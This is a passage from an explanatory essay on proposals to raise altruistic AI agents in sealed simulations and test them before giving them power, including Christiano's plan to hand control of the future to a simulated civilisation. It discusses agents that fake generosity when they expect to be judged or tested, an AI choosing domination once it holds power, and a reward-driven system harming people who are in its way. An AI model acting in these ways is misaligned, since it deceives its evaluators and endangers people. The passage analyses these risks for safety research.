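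Leaving religion out of the simulation might not work, because agents could invent it. Cannell points out that people on separate continents came to believe in an afterlife that depends on how a person lived or died. He would therefore give agents a belief system without such judgement, or one that judges them on something unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs, for example, believed in a paradise for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases. That belief might change how an agent behaves in a thunderstorm, but it would give the agent no additional reason to share its food. The reviewer thought Cannell assumed too close a resemblance between AIs and humans, and doubted that it would be practical to simulate enough agents for a religion like Christianity to develop.

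Besides divine judgement, another wrong reason to help others is to look good. People have this motive, and agents that acquired human altruism might acquire it too. In the real world, such an agent might give people what makes it look generous instead of what they need.

Cannell's remedy would bring human culture into the simulation. Human writers would create the belief systems and settings, with help from language models, and people might play characters who guide the first agents' training. If an agent sacrificed itself for others, it might have learned to do so from a human story about a hero or from a human player. The result would therefore not show that morality can arise without human culture. That might not matter to a developer who only wanted a safe product, but even that developer would want to know whether the altruism depended on one particular story. Testing the same agent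 design in worlds created by different writers would help to answer that.

### A system that learns without human data

Companies that want more capable AI may come closer to a sealed world than Cannell would, though for other reasons. David Silver, a leading researcher behind AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, and that four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues have since joined it.

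The company wants to build what it calls a superlearner. Index Ventures, one of its investors, describes this in *The Superlearner* as a system that would learn everything from its own experience, without relying on human data, and would eventually rediscover language and science. As an investor, Index Ventures has an interest in making this sound achievable. FutureSearch forecasts that the first public result will come in early 2028, most likely from games or simulated environments.

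An agent trained without human data would still have a goal set by humans, because, as Kahn notes, the trainer establishes the reward in reinforcement learning. A superlearner's pursuit of its goal could affect people, unlike AlphaZero's. If its trainer rewarded only scientific discoveries, the superlearner would have no reason to avoid harming anyone who got in the way of a discovery.

A language model can describe what people consider cruel, even if it doesn't always act on this. A superlearner would have to learn this from contact with people. It might learn something about cooperation from other agents in its simulations, but their needs could be very different from human ones. If it also invented its own language, people would have to learn that language before they could ask for its reasons. Its developers could learn more about the risk to people by adding much weaker agents to its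 simulations and watching how it treated them than by watching it among equals.

### Civilisations as successors

In 2018, Christiano suggested that if people could not build an AI that reliably tries to do what they want, some other AIs might still be "good successors", to which people could reasonably give control of the future. He defined a good successor as an AI for which handing over control is better than a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the other outcome is worth 100, the successor's future must be worth more than 90.

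Christiano warned that an AI can deserve sympathy without being a good successor. People often picture AIs as children who will go out into the universe and make strange art. He thought it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

His most detailed example of a possible good successor is a simulated civilisation. The plan has four steps:

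1. Simulate the Earth, and restart until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation.
2. Stop the simulation when this civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours.
3. Find out whether it would hand control to a simulated civilisation like itself instead of accepting a serious risk of extinction.
4. If it would, show it the real world and give it control.

The argument for the plan starts from the golden rule. If people lived in the simulation, they would want its creators to treat them this way. If every civilisation followed the plan, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to gamble on extinction. The third step stops selfish civilisations from both keeping their own world and receiving someone else's. Christiano added that people may have a selfish reason to be generous, because they might be in such a simulation themselves, with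 someone assessing them.

This civilisation could develop in a sealed world, and its morality would come from its own history. Christiano suspected that small differences from Earth, such as planets 10% smaller, would not matter much morally. He may be right about planets, but the way a species reproduces could matter a great deal. A civilisation of Darwin's hive-bees might treat other civilisations generously enough to pass the third step, while its members still considered it a duty to kill their brothers.

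Simulating human evolution in particular would reduce this risk. Designers would try to reproduce the food, predators, families and rival groups that shaped our ancestors, in the hope of getting similar values. One commenter on Christiano's argument thought that human values are such a small part of the range of possible values that a good successor would have to come from a process that roughly copies them, such as rerunning evolution. But the commenter added that if this worked, it would basically produce more humans, who would not help much in making other AI safe. Their values might not be safe either, since humans may yet destroy themselves.

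Another objection in the comments concerns the third step. To see what a simulated civilisation would do, people might have to let it run its own simulation, and the civilisation inside that one might have to run another. Each can use only part of the computing power of the one that simulates it, so control would pass to smaller and smaller civilisations. People could instead try to predict the decision without a full simulation, but the critic thought that this would require an understanding of alien societies that people don't have, and might be about as hard as making AI safe.

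Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could also run many partial tests. They could show the simulation's inhabitants faked results from a simulation project, repeat the decision under different conditions, and recruit some inhabitants to explain how their society would decide. This is a reasonable answer if the inhabitants are honest, but a civilisation that realised it was being tested could pretend to be generous, much like an agent that expects divine judgement.

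Christiano called the plan implausible and did not recommend it. He preferred an AI that does what people want, because it would leave them time to think before doing anything irreversible. He tentatively guessed that good successors might recover 25% of the value people would lose by failing to build such an AI, but said more thought could lower this estimate to 0 or raise it above 90%.

### A large advantage in power

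A commenter on Cannell's 2010 proposal objected that most people are friendly mainly to those with nearly equal power, citing abusive police officers and adults who don't take children seriously. The objection has some support, because reciprocity and partner choice may not restrain the most powerful agent in a world if it no longer needs anyone's help. A population of equals could therefore live together peacefully for thousands of generations without showing how any member would act if it had far more power than the rest.

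Cannell's later proposal answers part of this objection, because the final choice gives one agent complete power and lets researchers observe what it does. But researchers can observe only one such choice in each world, whereas a powerful AI in the real world could face similar temptations many times. Suppose a design has an independent 1% chance of choosing domination at each opportunity. It would have about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of passing the test in all of 20 separate worlds. Outside the simulation, it would be more likely than not to choose domination at least once in its first 69 opportunities.

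The final choice is also unusually clear. An agent that would refuse to let everyone die might still accept a series of small increases in its power, each with a good excuse. The size of the simulated world could matter too. The reviewer worried that agents would be less ambitious in a world with few apparent resources than in ours, so an agent content to rule a village in the simulation might seek more power outside it.

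In reply, Cannell proposes testing agents repeatedly at increasing levels of ability and looking for a trend, which he hopes will lead to a theory of how altruism changes as agents become more capable. But the trend could change in agents only slightly more capable than the last ones tested, and a far more powerful system would be well outside the tested range.

### Neighbours and strangers

Agents that care about their simulated neighbours may not recognise humans as the same kind of being. Cannell himself says that an agent raised in a cartoon world would see only a cartoon reality and find ours strange. If its concern developed by attaching to cartoon faces, a human face might not trigger it. Attachment can go wrong in a similar way in goslings, which normally follow their mother but may follow a person instead if they see one at the right moment after hatching.

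Simulated agents could find it harder to recognise people as agents if they think much faster than we do. Christiano supposes that a simulated civilisation might run about 1,000 times faster than ours. To its members, a person who took ten seconds to answer a question would seem to take almost three hours, and they might think of people roughly as we think of plants.

Under Cannell's plan, the agent that leaves the laboratory would usually be a new one raised among people, so its concern could attach to human faces and voices from the start. But this makes the evidence from the simulation indirect. Cannell also argues that minds differ mainly because they grow up in different worlds. The more upbringing matters, the less we can learn from an agent's conduct in a fantasy world about an agent of the same design raised on the internet. His tests would be most reliable if altruism depended on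 the design and hardly at all on upbringing, which is closer to Byrnes's view.

Developers could get better evidence by varying the agents' upbringing as much as possible within the simulation. If agents of one design become altruists in villages, cities and worlds with several unfamiliar species, there is more reason to expect them to be altruistic among people. The agents should also meet strangers who look and sound unlike anyone they knew when young.

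### What realism would cost

A world that could produce something like human morality might need an enormous amount of computing power. Cannell estimates that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Suppose a simulation of human evolution has 10,000 individuals with brains of that size and covers 2 million years, each lasting about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. The brains alone would need

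10⁴ × (2 × 10⁶) × (3.15 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁶ ≈ 6 × 10³³ operations

A million graphics processors, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 200,000 years to run the simulation. Starting it from the first nervous systems would take far more computation. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all nervous systems in evolutionary history had done the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ operations.

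Simpler agents need much less computation. The largest networks in the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues have about 25,000 weights, and each weight takes about two operations per step. With 60,000 agents and 2 million steps, these networks would do about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. One of the same processors could do that in six seconds at full speed. The human simulation would need about a billion billion times as many operations. A moral code presumably requires an amount between these two, but nobody knows how much.

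Simulating the landscape need not take much more computation. Video games already compute in detail only what a player can see, and Cannell would do the same for his agents. Christiano suggested that researchers might predict what a modern society would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people.

Reducing the number of agents is harder. The reviewer thought that a village would reveal many kinds of psychopath, but not how agents treat other groups. Cannell replied that large populations would require almost no extra resources, because developers would train many agents at once anyway. He estimated that 1,000 processors could run between 100 and 1,000 human-level agents at normal speed, but only if the agents shared most of their skills and memories.

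That saving would weaken the test. If an agent helps a neighbour that is nearly a copy of itself, this is poor evidence that it would help a stranger. Cannell accepts that too much sharing would produce a hive mind. He also suggests spreading similar agents across different worlds, which would avoid the problem within each world but leave developers with fewer agents for each one.

### Whether the agents could suffer

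Another commenter told Cannell in 2010 that he was "suggesting putting an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the moral implications.

Nobody knows whether simulated agents could suffer. Many philosophers think a computer could have experiences if it ran the right process, but they disagree about what that process is. The grid world's tiny networks are unlikely to have experiences. It is more plausible that agents with memories, attachments and a fear of loss would, and agents would need these traits, among others, to develop a morality.

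Evolution would also require many deaths. If the 10,000 individuals in the example lived for 30 years on average, one run would contain about 670 million lives. An experiment with 160 such worlds, some with famines introduced by the researchers, would contain more than 100 billion lives, roughly the number of people who have ever lived.

In a 2022 essay, Cannell suggests that designers might be able to avoid pain in simulated agents or fake it. He argues that human pain goes beyond what a learning agent needs, because it can drive people to suicide, which an agent motivated only by empowerment would never choose. He also suggests that researchers could store the agents and revive them later. He estimates that storing the 10 terabytes a human-like mind might need costs about $100 a year, and that the electricity to run such a mind could eventually cost about $10 a year. He thinks people should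 treat simulated agents as they would want to be treated in the same position, but should weigh this against the danger of creating a powerful and selfish AI.

Storing the agents would keep open the possibility of a better life later, but it would not undo their past suffering, and it would depend on people continuing to pay for it. Keeping the agents from feeling pain might also keep them from developing compassion, if compassion evolves as a response to others' pain.

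Faking pain works better for testing a finished design than for evolving a population. In a test, a character controlled by the program could cry and limp without feeling anything, and the agent under test would still have to decide whether to help. Researchers couldn't fake the pain of a whole evolving population, because selection acts on the members' own needs and losses. To study how morality begins, researchers could start with the simplest agents that might develop norms, and move on to more complex ones only if those failed to develop them.
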